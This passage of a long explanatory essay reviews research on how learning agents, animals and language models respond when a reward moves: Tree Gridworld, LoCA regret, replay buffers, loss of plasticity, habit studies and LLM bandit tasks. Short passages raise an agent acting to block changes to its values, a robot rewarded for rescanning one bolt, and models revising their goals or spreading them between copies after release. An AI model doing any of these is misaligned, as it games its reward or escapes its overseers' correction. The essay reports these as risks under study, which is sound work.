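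A reader challenged Byrnes in the comments under the essay, arguing that correction needs a reward that differs between the two goals, and that in some cases no such reward ever arrives. Someone may come to value all sentient minds, or only flesh-and-blood humans, and nothing in everyday life rewards one conclusion over the other. Byrnes replied that the reader seemed to imagine a fixed stock of reward data, whereas a learning agent keeps receiving more. The reader answered that a sufficiently coherent agent would act to prevent further changes to its values, and that agents will eventually do work that people can't judge. Byrnes accepted both points. The first is a case of irreversible action, and on the second the two agreed that nobody can write a reward function that remains reliable up to superhuman ability. They still disagree mostly about how many situations are like the swapped bins,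 where a reward soon exposes the mistake.

### The forest that did not grow back

Shah and colleagues tested an agent of this kind in Tree Gridworld, a 10 × 10 grid with up to ten trees. The agent earns 1 point for each tree it chops down. New trees grow at random, faster when more trees are standing. With $n$ trees left, the chance of a new one is

$$r = \max\!\left(r_{\min},\; r_{\max}\,\frac{\ln(1+n)}{\ln(1+n_{\max})}\right),$$

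where $r_{\max}$ is 0.3, $n_{\max}$ is 10 and $r_{\min}$ is one in a million. Working this out for a few cases shows how abruptly the situation changes when the last tree falls:

| Trees standing | Chance of a new tree per step | Average wait in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.288 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 0.224 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 0.087 | 11.5 |
| 0 | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 |

Chopping the last tree gives the agent one point, the same as any other tree, but the agent then loses almost all its future reward. The best policy is therefore to chop freely when there are many trees and hold back when there are few.

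One policy learned continuously from 256 copies of the grid at once, with no episodes or resets. At first it moved at random and rarely cut down a tree, so most copies had ten trees. Its reward rose as it got better at chopping. Until then it had been so clumsy that chopping faster was always an improvement, so it had no experience of the difference between chopping as fast as possible and chopping sustainably. It kept chopping when only one to three trees remained, stripped most of the copies bare, and earned almost nothing for a long period.

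The policy recovered as it kept learning. Shah and colleagues measured its attraction to trees on a scale where 0 is random movement and 1 is always going for a tree. The attraction first fell to nearly zero when one to three trees were left, and the forests began to grow back. By the end, it was near zero with up to six trees and rose sharply at seven, and the copies usually held six to nine trees. These figures come from one run picked at random, but other runs went the same way.

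Some critics of the paper count this as a success, since the agent made one bad mistake and then learned exactly what its designers wanted. The result supports Byrnes's claim that continued reward corrects a wrong goal. But the recovery depended on favourable conditions. With 256 bare grids, a tree appears in one of them about every 3,900 steps on average, while with a single grid the average wait would be a million steps. When Shah and colleagues set the minimum growth rate to zero, the agent drove the trees extinct and never recovered, even though it was still learning, because there were no trees left to learn from.

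The collapse also shows a limit of watching for lost reward. The agent's reward was at its highest until the trees ran out, so a detector that waited for a drop would have triggered only after the damage was done. To hold back in time, the agent would have needed to predict what an empty grid would be like without having seen one.

### Changing the reward in one corner

Prediction of this kind is the main attraction of *model-based* reinforcement learning. A model-based agent learns what each action leads to and what reward it brings, and uses this model to plan. A *model-free* agent learns only how good each action has turned out to be. If a road closes, a model-based agent can in principle work out a new route at once, while a model-free agent has to learn one by trial and error.

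van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, devised a test of whether agents actually do this. The name stands for Local Change Adaptation, and the idea comes from experiments that neuroscientists use to distinguish planning from habit. An environment has two end points, T1 and T2. In the first phase, T1 brings a reward of 4 and T2 brings 2, and the agent trains from starting points all over the environment until it has learned both. In the second phase, the reward at T1 drops to 1. Nobody tells the agent, and it now starts every episode close to T1, inside a zone it can't leave. It therefore sees the new reward many times but nothing of the rest of the world. Finally the experimenters put it back in the middle. An agent that can combine the new fact with its old knowledge should go straight to T2.

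In the warehouse, this would be a robot that spends a week at the far end of aisle A, where the bolts have run low, and then has to choose an aisle from the workbench. The robot can easily notice the lost reward in the aisle, but it also needs to change its behaviour elsewhere. The grid learner of Anderson and colleagues had trouble applying what it noticed in its penalised corner to its behaviour in other places.

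The measure in this first version is the *LoCA regret*,

$$\sum_i (1 - f_i)\,\Delta,$$

where $f_i$ is the share of trips in the $i$-th test that reach T2 in time and $\Delta$ is the number of training steps between tests. An agent that goes to T2 from the start scores zero. An agent that has to relearn the whole route accumulates a high score while it does so.

On a small grid, a planner with a simple table of transitions and rewards scored exactly zero, even when van Seijen and colleagues made it learn ten times more slowly. Q-learning scored about 39,500. More surprising was what happened when they changed how far ahead the model predicted:

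| Steps ahead the model predicts | Regret without the first two phases | LoCA regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42,980 | 1,680 |
| 2 | 40,250 | 24,870 |
| 5 | 34,510 | 34,770 |

Predicting further ahead helped an agent that was learning the task from scratch but badly hurt one that had to adapt. A model that predicts five steps ahead from a single action fills in the other four actions based on what the agent used to do. Its predictions therefore reflect the agent's old habit of going to T1.

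van Seijen and colleagues then tested MuZero, a DeepMind system that plans with a learned model and had achieved record results on Atari games. The task was Mountain Car, a simple classic in which an underpowered cart has to build up speed to climb a hill, with a second end point added in the valley. MuZero's best regret was 2,240, compared with 7,300 for a model-free method called Sarsa. It clearly transferred something, but it was well short of zero on a task far simpler than most Atari games. A second system, PlaNet, couldn't solve this version of the task at all and so received no score.

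### Old experience as a help and a hindrance

Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) simplified the test in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*. They asked only whether an agent that had mastered the first phase could also get close to the best possible reward in the second, wherever it started.

The first experiments compared three small planners that had learned the first phase equally well. Only the first planner adapted. After each step, it recalculated the value of a randomly chosen location, so T1's reduced reward gradually affected the values of all locations. The second recalculated only the value of its current location, which in the second phase was always near T1. The third predicted two steps ahead and had the problem just described. Both earned less than Sarsa, which hadn't adapted at all. Sarsa kept going to T1 and collecting 1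 point, while these two planners mostly wandered back and forth and got nothing. An agent that has partly adapted to a change may therefore do worse, at least for a time, than one that hasn't adapted at all.

Wan and colleagues then tested two systems that learn from camera images, PlaNet and DreamerV2. The task was to steer a jointed arm so that its tip rested on one of two targets. This time both systems learned the first phase but failed the second.

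The cause lay in the *replay buffer*, a store of past experience from which these systems repeatedly draw samples to train their model. In the second phase the buffer still held many records of T1 paying 4. A network trained to minimise squared error predicts roughly the average of what it sees, so with $N$ old records and $M$ new ones it would predict a reward at T1 of about

$$\frac{4N + M}{N + M}.$$

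This falls below the 2 points available at T2 only when $M$ is more than twice $N$. The longer the agent has been successful, the more failures it needs before that happens, much as the fifteen good trips to shelf A slowed the robot that kept a running total. DreamerV2's model did keep overestimating T1, even in a third phase when the agent could move freely again.

Discarding old records can correct an outdated estimate, but it can also make the network forget things that are still true. When Wan and colleagues emptied the buffer at the moment of the change, which an agent could not do without knowing that moment, the estimate at T1 became correct but the estimates for the rest of the environment became completely wrong. The network was training only on experience from around T1, and this overwrote what it had learned about everywhere else, including the reward at T2, an effect called *catastrophic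 forgetting*. A larger buffer reduces this forgetting but keeps more outdated records.

One method in the study avoided the dilemma. It used a linear model in which each feature covers only a small part of the environment, so a correction in one place hardly affects the others. It adapted quickly and came close to the best possible reward. When a neural network replaced the linear model, the problem returned, and none of the buffer sizes or sampling rules tested removed it.

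Two later papers try to give neural networks the same separation. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) changes which records the buffer discards. An ordinary buffer drops its oldest record when it is full, whereas this one drops the oldest record from the neighbourhood of the new one, so each new visit to T1 pushes out an old visit to T1 and leaves the records of T2 alone. A separate network defines the neighbourhoods by learning to place situations close together when a single action leads from one to the other. The agent needs no detector, because it replaces old experience wherever it goes, whether or not anything has changed. With this buffer, versions of PlaNet and DreamerV2 adapted substantially better. However, the neighbourhoods are learned from random movement at the start of training,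 which Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues acknowledge may not cover a more complicated environment.

In *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024) divide the model itself. The agent groups situations by the reward they bring and keeps a separate model and a separate store of experience for each group. A classifier learns which rewards are normal. When an abnormal reward arrives, the agent identifies the group it belongs to, empties that group's store, and retrains only that group's model. Alver and colleagues also made the test harder by adding noise to the rewards and making the ground near T1 slippery after the change. They report that their agents, including versions of PlaNet and Dreamer, adapt in four environments.

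The division suits this test particularly well because its rewards fall into neat regions. A drop from 4 to 1 introduces a reward the agent has never seen. But if the classifier uses only the size of a reward, it could entirely miss a drop from 4 to 2, because the agent has already seen a reward of 2.

As Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues point out, all of these experiments leave out exploration. The agent has already learned that T2 brings 2 points and only has to remember it. In the original stockroom, shelf B held nuts throughout training, so a robot with perfect memory and planning would conclude that neither shelf was any good.

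### Detecting the change and looking again

An agent in that position has to start exploring again, and a change detector can signal when. *DARLING* and several bandit algorithms in earlier sections use one. *Adapting the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Changing Action Spaces* adds one to Q-learning in a system called MORPHIN. MORPHIN monitors the total reward of each episode with the Page–Hinkley test, a relative of CUSUM that compares each new value with the running average. When the test raises an alarm, the agent returns to fully random exploration and then gradually reduces it. It keeps its table of values as a starting point, unlike Anderson and colleagues' learner, which started from scratch.

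MORPHIN also learns faster when it is surprised. Its learning rate is

$$\alpha^{*} = \alpha + (\alpha_{\max} - \alpha)\,\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(|\delta| - k)}},$$

where $\delta$ is the bracket from the Q-learning update and $k$ was 5 in the experiments. An error of 5 puts the learning rate halfway between its normal and maximum values, and an error of 10 takes it almost to the maximum. Since reaching the goal was worth 100 points, an agent that arrived to find the goal gone would revise its estimate very quickly.

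The goal started in one corner of a 9 × 9 grid and moved to the opposite corner every 300 episodes. Over 1,000 trials, MORPHIN took an average of 136 episodes to settle on the new route after the first move, 175 after the second and 168 after the third. Ordinary Q-learning took 256 episodes after the first move and, after later moves, never settled on the new route before the goal moved again. It kept updating its table throughout but lacked exploration, which the experimenters had set to decline once and never recover. This makes it a weak baseline, but the result clearly shows that leaving the learning algorithm on is not enough.

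The second experiment simulated traffic lights at a junction of two lanes. At episode 3,000 the traffic grew heavier. The detector detected the change and MORPHIN soon recovered, while ordinary Q-learning did badly for a long time. The detector's alarm also gave the agent new, more aggressive signal phases for heavy traffic, so detection alone may not explain the recovery. At episode 8,000 the traffic became lighter, and the detector did not detect it because the rewards in light traffic all lay within the range the agent had already seen and the shift was too small to cross the threshold.

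This miss did little visible harm, because both agents scored better in the lighter traffic without doing anything differently. But if different light timings would have suited the new conditions better, nothing prompted MORPHIN to look for them. The detector's thresholds were also set by trial and error to match the size of the rewards in each environment, which an engineer can't do in advance for a change nobody has foreseen.

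### Learning from a guide who leaves

*Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* (Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations in which learners searched a 10 × 10 grid with walls for rewards of 25, 50 or 75 points. Some learners could watch an expert for the first ten episodes. The expert then disappeared, and all the learners went on learning alone for ten more. In one experiment, two of the rewards swapped values when the expert left.

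Some learners were model-free and others were model-based. Within each kind, one learner worked alone, one copied the expert's movements by stepping towards the expert, and one gave a bonus to the value of any action it saw the expert take.

After the swap, performance dropped at first for every learner except the model-free one that had worked alone. All the model-based learners then recovered. The model-free learner that had copied movements collapsed because it had lost the expert, not because the rewards had changed. It collapsed just as badly in another experiment where the rewards stayed the same, so the resemblance to the sphere agent's failure is superficial. It had spent ten episodes on the expert's paths, had learned little about anything off them, and had no model to work out the rest.

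The model-based copier had the same narrow experience when the expert left, but it could replay that experience and calculate new values from it, and it ended up among the best. The model-free learner that gave bonuses to the expert's actions also did well when the rewards stayed in place. The simulations suggest that what a learner takes from its guide matters, and that copying movements leaves it with the least to rely on. They don't show that model-free learners in general fail when rewards move.

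The experts in these simulations were always right while they were present, so none of the learners had to decide whether to stop following one. Keßler and colleagues did find a small instance of the second exception that Byrnes describes. Where two equally good routes led to a reward, agents tended to settle on one and never update their values for the other, even though they were learning continuously.

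Nobody has reported an experiment in which the sphere agent's weights keep changing while it follows the anti-expert. The penalties would presumably weaken its habit of following. It is much less certain that the agent would then learn to find the order alone, because the agents that trained without a guide never did.

### When the network stops being able to learn

Neural networks often become worse at learning as training continues, unlike a table of values, which can take in new rewards as easily on its millionth update as on its first. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on long sequences of tasks, such as telling apart one pair of image categories after another. The networks learned the early tasks well but later ones less and less well, until they did no better than a shallow network. The researchers also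 found this decline in reinforcement learning, including in a simulated four-legged robot walking on ground that changed from slippery to rough and back.

This *loss of plasticity* is a loss of the ability to learn new things, unlike catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old knowledge. It seems to have several causes. Some units come to output zero for almost every input, and the usual training algorithm can no longer adjust them. Weights also tend to grow, so an update of a given size makes less difference. Finally, many units come to respond in much the same way.

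An agent in this condition could detect a lost reward, explore, find the better option and still fail to adopt it. The failure would also be easy to miss during testing, because it appears only after long use. Dohare and colleagues propose a remedy called *continual backpropagation*, which resets a small number of the least useful units to random starting values at regular intervals. Networks trained this way kept their ability to learn throughout the experiments. They conclude that a lifetime of learning requires a steady supply of random variation as well as weight adjustments that reduce error. Sutton, a co-author, had reached a similar conclusion about actions in the maze experiments more than thirty years earlier.

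### Language models after release

The language models that people use every day mostly do not learn this way yet. Developers usually finish with safety training and then release the model with fixed weights. After that, it can adapt to a user only through its input and stored notes.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that safety training currently has a "last-mover advantage" because nothing changes the model afterwards, and that continued learning would remove that advantage. The essay describes three ways a model's goals could then change during use. Developers would lose control over how the model generalises from new experience. The model might reason about its own objectives and revise them to make them more consistent. Goals could also spread between copies of the model, through shared memory or through learning from each other's output.

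The ability to drop an outdated habit is therefore hard to separate from the ability to drop an intended one. In the warehouse, the engineers want the robot to stop going to shelf A when the bolts move, but to keep delivering bolts even if it finds that rescanning the same one brings more reward. If the reward depends only on the scanner's output, training would reinforce both changes.

Shared memory raises the same issue even when the weights stay fixed. If a fleet of robots reads from one log, the first robot to find bolts on shelf B could redirect all the others within one trip, but an old entry listing shelf A could mislead the whole fleet just as fast.

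## How do animals, people and language models respond when a reward moves?

Animals learn throughout their lives, but they too sometimes keep working for a reward that has lost its value. Psychologists have been moving, stopping and devaluing rewards in laboratory experiments for about a century, and several of their tests are simple enough to give to a language model as text.

### Four standard tests

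*Reversal learning* is the task closest to the swapped bins. The subject chooses repeatedly between two options, and the better one becomes the worse one without warning. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* uses a version in which one option is rewarded on 80% of tries and the other on 20%, and the probabilities swap after 50 tries. Both options are in view throughout, so the test isolates how quickly feedback overturns a settled preference.

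In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the subject matches each new card to one of four others by colour, shape or number of symbols, and learns only whether the match was right. After a run of right answers, the rule changes to a different attribute. Switching to another fixed choice doesn't help because the cards vary from round to round, so the subject has to find the new rule. Applying the old rule after the change is called a *perseverative error*.

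In *extinction*, the reward stops and nothing replaces it. The sensible response is to give up, so the test measures persistence separately from the ability to find a better option.

In *outcome devaluation*, the experimenter goes further and withholds the feedback. A rat first learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then removes the lever and makes the rat ill after it eats the food, until it refuses to eat it. When the lever is returned, pressing it delivers nothing, so the rat never experiences pressing as leading to food it no longer wants. A rat that connects the lever with the food and the food with illness should press less from the start. A rat that has stored only how good pressing used to be should press as much as a rat whose food was never paired with illness.

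To test devaluation in the warehouse robot, an experimenter would hand it bolts at the bench until it had seen the scanner give −1 for each, then switch the scanner off and watch whether it still went to shelf A. Van Seijen and colleagues ran a similar test, in which they lowered the reward at one end point while the agent was confined nearby.

### Rats that press for food they no longer want

Adams (1982), in *Variations in the Sensitivity of Instrumental Responding to Reinforcer Devaluation*, found that more practice made rats less sensitive to a change in their reward. Rats learned to press a lever for sugar pellets, with some earning 100 pellets and others 500. Adams then used illness to make some rats in each group averse to the pellets. Among the rats that had earned 100, those with the aversion pressed less than those without it. Among the rats that had earned 500, those with the aversion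 pressed about as much as those without it, even though they would no longer eat the pellets.

The overtrained rats still knew what the lever was for, but that knowledge no longer controlled what they did. Coutureau and Killcross tested this in *Inactivation of the infralimbic prefrontal cortex reinstates goal-directed responding in overtrained rats* (2003). They trained rats for a long time and then, just before the final test, temporarily silenced a small region at the front of the brain. Overtrained rats pressed less for the devalued food when the region was silenced, but kept pressing as before when it was working.

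Nobody has reported a comparable intervention on the agent that followed the anti-expert.

The effect of overtraining is less well established in people. In *A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning*, Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty (2009) had volunteers press buttons for snacks, then let them eat one of the snacks until they were sick of it. Those with three days of practice kept pressing for that snack, while those with one day cut back. But de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) ran five similar experiments, reported in *Shifting the balance between goals and habits: Five failures in experimental habit induction*, and could not produce the effect by training people for longer. People may think about what they are doing when they know someone is testing them, or a few days of button pressing may be too little to form a habit.

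### Why a competent animal might stop checking

The most influential account of the rats comes from Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*. They propose that the brain estimates the value of an action in two ways. In *goal-directed* control, it works through the consequences, much as a model-based agent does. In *habitual* control, it looks up a stored value that past rewards have built up, as in Q-learning. For a single lever, the two estimates are roughly

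$$V_{\text{goal}} = P(\text{pellet}\mid\text{press})\,u(\text{pellet}), \qquad V_{\text{habit}} \leftarrow V_{\text{habit}} + \alpha\,(r - V_{\text{habit}}),$$

where $u$ is how much the rat wants a pellet now and $r$ is the reward that follows a press. Illness lowers $u$, so the first estimate falls immediately. The second can change only when the rat presses and something follows.

Daw and colleagues suggest that behaviour is controlled by either planning or stored values, depending on which gives the more certain estimate. Planning makes good use of limited experience, because one new fact about the world can correct every plan that depends on it. But a brain has to take shortcuts when it searches through consequences, and the resulting errors don't disappear with practice. Stored values are unreliable at first but keep improving with practice.

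An example with invented numbers shows how control could pass from planning to habit. Suppose that after $n$ presses the habit's stored value has an error variance of $1/n$, while planning has one of $0.1/n + 0.003$. The part of planning's error variance that shrinks with practice is a tenth as large as the habit's, but the 0.003 remains however many presses there are. The two variances are equal when $0.9/n = 0.003$, which gives $n = 300$. Planning is therefore more reliable after 100 presses and the habit is more reliable after 500, as in the two groups of rats.

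The account also covers some exceptions. Rats that work two levers for two different foods often stay sensitive to devaluation even after long training. In the simulations by Daw and colleagues, this happens because experience is spread over more possibilities, so the stored values take longer to become reliable. Actions immediately before the food, such as going to the tray, stay sensitive for longer than the earlier lever press, because planning one step ahead requires few shortcuts.

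If this is right, the rat's insensitivity is reasonable. In a stable world, the stored value is easier to consult and more accurate, and food that has been good 500 times rarely turns bad suddenly. A capable animal can therefore fail to respond to a lost reward because its way of allocating control is generally sensible. This weakens the argument that any agent that misses a payoff change must lack competence.

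This excuse does not apply to the agent among the spheres, however. The rats missed a loss that they had not yet experienced by pressing the lever. When experimenters let such rats earn the devalued pellets again, the pellets no longer keep them pressing. A habit in this sense changes with direct experience, because its stored value falls each time the outcome is worse than expected. The sphere agent did experience its penalties, but its weights were fixed, so any value that training had stored for following could not fall.

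### Unreliable rewards and slow extinction

An animal also gives up more slowly if its reward was never reliable. Humphreys showed this with people in 1939, in *The effect of random alternation of reinforcement on the acquisition and extinction of conditioned eyelid reactions*. Volunteers learned to blink at a signal that came before a puff of air to the eye. After the puffs stopped, those who had received a puff on only half the trials kept blinking longer than those who had received one every time. Psychologists have since found the same pattern in rats and pigeons rewarded with food.

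This looks odd if reward simply strengthens a response, because the response with fewer rewards turns out to be the more persistent. It makes better sense if the learner is weighing evidence of a change, as with the unreliable shelf. Suppose a lever used to pay with probability $p$ and may now have stopped paying altogether. A failure has probability $1-p$ if the lever still works and 1 if it doesn't, so each failure multiplies the odds that it has stopped by $1/(1-p)$. Starting from odds of 1 to 99, a learner passes even odds after the following number of failures in a row:

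| Chance of reward before the change | Failures needed | Rewards those tries would once have brought |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 3.5 |
| 0.25 | 16 | 4.0 |
| 0.1 | 44 | 4.4 |

The second column varies by a factor of 22, but the third varies much less. This kind of learner gives up after missing a few expected rewards, however many tries that takes. In *Time, Rate, and Conditioning*, Gallistel and Gibbon (2000) similarly argue that real pigeons trained with unreliable rewards make more unrewarded responses before giving up than those trained with reliable ones, but miss about the same number of expected rewards.

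The psychologist E. J. Capaldi offered a rival explanation in the 1960s. An animal with unreliable rewards often fails, tries again and succeeds, so it learns to treat failure as a signal to continue. On this view, training has rewarded persistence, and the animal isn't estimating anything. The two explanations are hard to distinguish by behaviour alone, and both may be true. Under either one, how long a learner persists depends on what failure meant in its past experience, and this applies to the sphere agent too.

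A rat that has stopped pressing a lever after the rewards ended often starts again after a rest, or when the experimenter returns it to the box where it first learned, so the old habit must have survived extinction in some form. Keeping the habit is useful when old conditions return, and an agent that erased its old policy after every sign that the reward had moved would lose that benefit.

### Practice at switching

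With enough practice, animals can learn to switch very quickly when a reward moves. In *The Formation of Learning Sets* (1949), Harlow gave monkeys hundreds of problems, each with a new pair of objects, one of which covered some food. They learned the early problems slowly. Later they chose correctly almost every time from the second try on, because they could tell from one look under either object where the food was. Harlow then added problems in which the food moved to the other object partway through. After many of these, the monkeys usually switched after a single failure.

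How quickly a monkey adapts to its hundredth reversal reflects what it learned from the first 99. Meta-reinforcement learning also uses experience on earlier tasks to speed up learning on later ones. When researchers compare an animal or a person with a trained agent, they are also comparing two learning histories, one of which usually includes many more changes in reward.

### Language models that stay with a choice

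Language models are unusual subjects for these tests because their training text describes many people changing their minds, including in these same experiments, but seldom contains a sequence of the model's own choices and the rewards that followed.

*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) reports the most rigid behaviour. DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 repeatedly chose between two imaginary planets that might hold gold. Each model played 200 games of 100 rounds per setting. In one version, both planets held gold with probability 0.25. With the least random sampling of answers, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 changed planets after only 3% of their failures to find gold, and GPT-4.1 after 9%. In at least 90% of games, each model chose the same planet in 80 or more of the 100 rounds. People in an earlier experiment had divided their visits about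 evenly.

The odds never changed in this experiment, so we can't conclude from it that these models would miss a change in payoff. When the two planets were equally good, the models found gold about 25 times in 100, which is the average for any strategy, so they lost nothing by staying on one planet. In another version, one planet yielded gold with probability 0.75 and the other with 0.25. Gemini 2.5 found gold 74 times, and the best possible average was 75. Wang and colleagues fault the models for seldom rechecking the poorer planet, but when the odds are fixed, each recheck loses half a find on average and gains nothing once it is clear which planet is better. Rarely switching was therefore close to the best strategy, though a player who suspected that the odds might change would have had a reason to check.

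They also fitted a simple learning rule to the choices and found that the models updated slowly and chose almost deterministically. However, the fitting procedure capped the parameter for determinism at 5, and nearly every estimate came out at the cap. If the favoured planet has an estimated value of 0.25 and the other has 0, the rule at its cap would still choose the other planet with probability $1/(1+e^{1.25})$, or about 22%. The models switched far less often than that. They were probably more deterministic than the capped rule allowed, so the fitted parameters are a poor guide to what they would do after a reversal.

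Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, did not produce useful exploration. At the highest temperature, Gemini 2.5 left the better planet more often, but it changed planets after 32% of its successes as well as 51% of its failures, and its finds fell from 74 to 50. It had become more willing to switch regardless of the evidence, whereas an agent that explores well does so when the evidence weakens.

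### Rewards that drift

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, used a task in which the rewards moved. Four options started with average payouts of 20, 40, 60 and 80 points. In every round, each average moved slightly towards 50 and also changed by a small random amount. The movement towards 50 alone would halve an option's initial advantage in about 42 rounds. The game lasted 300 rounds, so a player who stayed with the early winner would eventually have the best option only by chance.

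Thirty-one people had already played this game in a laboratory. Zhang and colleagues compared them with GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, and with three models built to reason before they answer: o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1. The people had the lowest regret. The models tended to commit heavily by about round 50 and adjust only after much contrary evidence. UCB, the bandit algorithm that assumes fixed rewards, behaved much the same.

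Zhang and colleagues compared the same models with reasoning turned up and down, and asked the simpler ones to think aloud before choosing. More reasoning cut regret substantially and brought Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 fairly close to the human participants. Changing the temperature had no consistent effect, so the benefit did not come from extra randomness.

Even with reasoning, though, the models did little *directed exploration*, which means choosing an option because its value has become uncertain. An option that a player hasn't tried for 100 rounds may now pay much more. The people gave this possibility some weight, but the models mostly didn't, and in some settings they appeared to avoid uncertain options. This is more a weakness in finding options that have improved than in noticing that the current one has got worse. The earlier bandit theory treats these as different problems,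 but total regret combines them.

The comparison with people has limits. Each model setting had only 15 games. People saw coloured buttons and had to remember their results, while the models received a written list of every past choice and reward. The list should have helped the models, which makes the people's lead more impressive.

### Rules that switch

Card sorting gave nearly the opposite result. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 120 people and five models 64 rounds of a card-sorting task. The models were GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The sorting rule changed after eight correct answers in a row. Four of the models made more correct matches than the people, and DeepSeek-R1 made about as many.

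Most of the errors by the four better models were perseverative, whereas the people made more errors of other kinds, which had little to do with the rule change. The models' pattern is what near-perfect play looks like, so it doesn't by itself show that they had trouble abandoning the old rule. When the rule changes without notice, even a perfect player has to apply the old rule once more to find out, and that counts as a perseverative error. Two attributes remain, so the player then picks the wrong one half the time. If each choice tests a single attribute, a perfect player averages one perseverative error and half an error of another kind per change, which makes two thirds of the errors perseverative.

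Li and colleagues reworded the standard instructions to make it harder for the models to rely on memorised descriptions of the test. They also tried 15 variations of the prompt and settings with GPT-4o, and its behaviour changed little. However, they told both the people and the models that the rule could change, so the players only had to notice when it did.

### The model that learned from people

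Centaur, which responded weakly to a reversal as described earlier, had been trained on human choices from 160 experiments. Its average over 32 runs in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) obscures two different failures. In some runs, Centaur settled on the first option and never switched. In others, it went back and forth between the two options, apparently regardless of the reward for either. Llama 3.1 70B, the general model Centaur was built from, reversed its choices more clearly.

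Yet Centaur predicted the next choice better than Llama when given a record of someone else's choices so far. The two results are compatible. Take an idealised player who stays with one option for 50 tries and with the other for the next 50. Of the 99 choices after the first, 98 repeat the one before, so a model that always predicts a repeat will be right 99% of the time, but it will never switch if it plays the game itself. Training that rewards prediction gives very little weight to the one choice that shows the player has noticed that the reward has moved. This may be why the extra training made Centaur less flexible, although the comparison doesn't prove it.

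The benchmark for a proper reversal in this test was a simulated learner rather than a group of people. The learner moves its estimate halfway to each new result, so two failures in a row lower its estimate for an option from 0.8 to 0.2. People often take longer to switch. But the choice of benchmark doesn't affect the comparison with Llama or the finding that some runs never switched. Centaur also made more perseverative errors than people at card sorting, a task it had not been trained on.

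### Why the results differ

| Test | Models | What a failure reveals | Reasoning before the answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two planets, fixed odds | DeepSeek, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 | Little | None | Seldom switched, at little cost |
| Four drifting options | Six models, GPT-4o mini to DeepSeek-R1 | Little | Varied by the researchers | Behind people, much less so with reasoning |
| Card sorting | Five models, GPT-4o to DeepSeek-R1 | The current rule is wrong | Built into two of the five | Four beat people |
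| One reversal | Centaur | Little | None | Weak, and absent in some runs |

The quality of the feedback explains much of the disagreement. In card sorting, a player who has been applying the right rule needs only one "incorrect" to know that the rule has changed. The best strategy is to stay after a success and switch after a failure. When rewards are noisy, that strategy would often make the player abandon good options, so the player must combine many results, in effect keeping the running score of evidence described earlier for the unreliable shelf.

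Reasoning seems to help most with that combining. In the planet game, each model had to reply with a single token, so it could not write out how many of its last ten visits had failed. Centaur also answered without reasoning. The best evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who varied the amount of reasoning while keeping the game the same. Reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o sorted cards better than people even though it didn't use reasoning, while DeepSeek-R1 did use it and performed no better than people.

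Instructions probably matter as well. A model that knows the rule may change has no reason to dismiss the first failure as noise. The prompt for the planet game described the odds as unknown but didn't mention that they could change. The experiments above differ in too many ways to show how much each factor contributes. Researchers could measure this by running the 80/20 reversal on the same model with and without a warning, and with and without room to reason.

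All of these models also date from 2024 or 2025. Their failures are evidence of how they behaved under particular prompts, and don't show that the models of late 2026 can't do better.

### When an agent's notes preserve a mistake

Many deployed language models keep notes from one task to the next, and these notes can determine how they respond to a failure. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) compared agents that store a record of what they did with agents that also store general rules inferred from those records. They tested Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma 4 31B, all with fixed weights, on household chores in a text game, online shopping and simple science experiments.

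After ten rounds of practice, agents that kept only records succeeded on 53.5% of new tasks on average. Those that kept both records and rules succeeded on 49.3%, and those that kept only rules on 49.0%. The most successful agents, at 59.9%, kept the records, worked out new guidance for each task when that seemed useful, and then discarded the guidance. A more direct comparison tested two versions of the agent that both used new guidance, but only one saved it for later tasks. Saving it lowered Llama 4 Scout's success at the household chores from 54.7% to 26.7%. Qwen3-Coder-Next's success fell much less, from 96.0% to 92.7%.

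Wang, Panaganti and Zhou suggest a mechanism they call *error reproduction*. Suppose the warehouse robot writes down a rule that shelf B is useless. It then stops going there, and its log comes to contain mostly trips to A. If the engineers delete the rule and ask for a new summary of the log, the robot may well conclude again that B is not worth visiting. The rule still has an influence after it is deleted because it affected which evidence the robot collected.

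The evidence for this loop is weaker than the evidence that saving rules did harm. It consists of statistical associations between flawed rules and later rules derived from work the flawed ones influenced, which could also arise if some tasks make the same mistake likely. The experiments also didn't change any rewards. A change in rewards should still make saved rules more dangerous, because a rule that was correct when the agent wrote it can become wrong. For example, the rule that bolts are on shelf A becomes false after the swap, although a dated record of trips to that shelf is still true.

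The best arrangement chose how to use its records partly by how well each method had worked before. Giving less weight to old results helped, but only in moderation. Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded at 96.0% of the household chores when each later entry reduced a result's weight by 0.2%, compared with 88.7% with no reduction and 87.3% with a 1% reduction. Three runs per setting are too few to locate the exact optimum, but the pattern resembles that of the bandit players, who also had to balance relying on outdated results against forgetting useful ones.

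### Games with no stated rules

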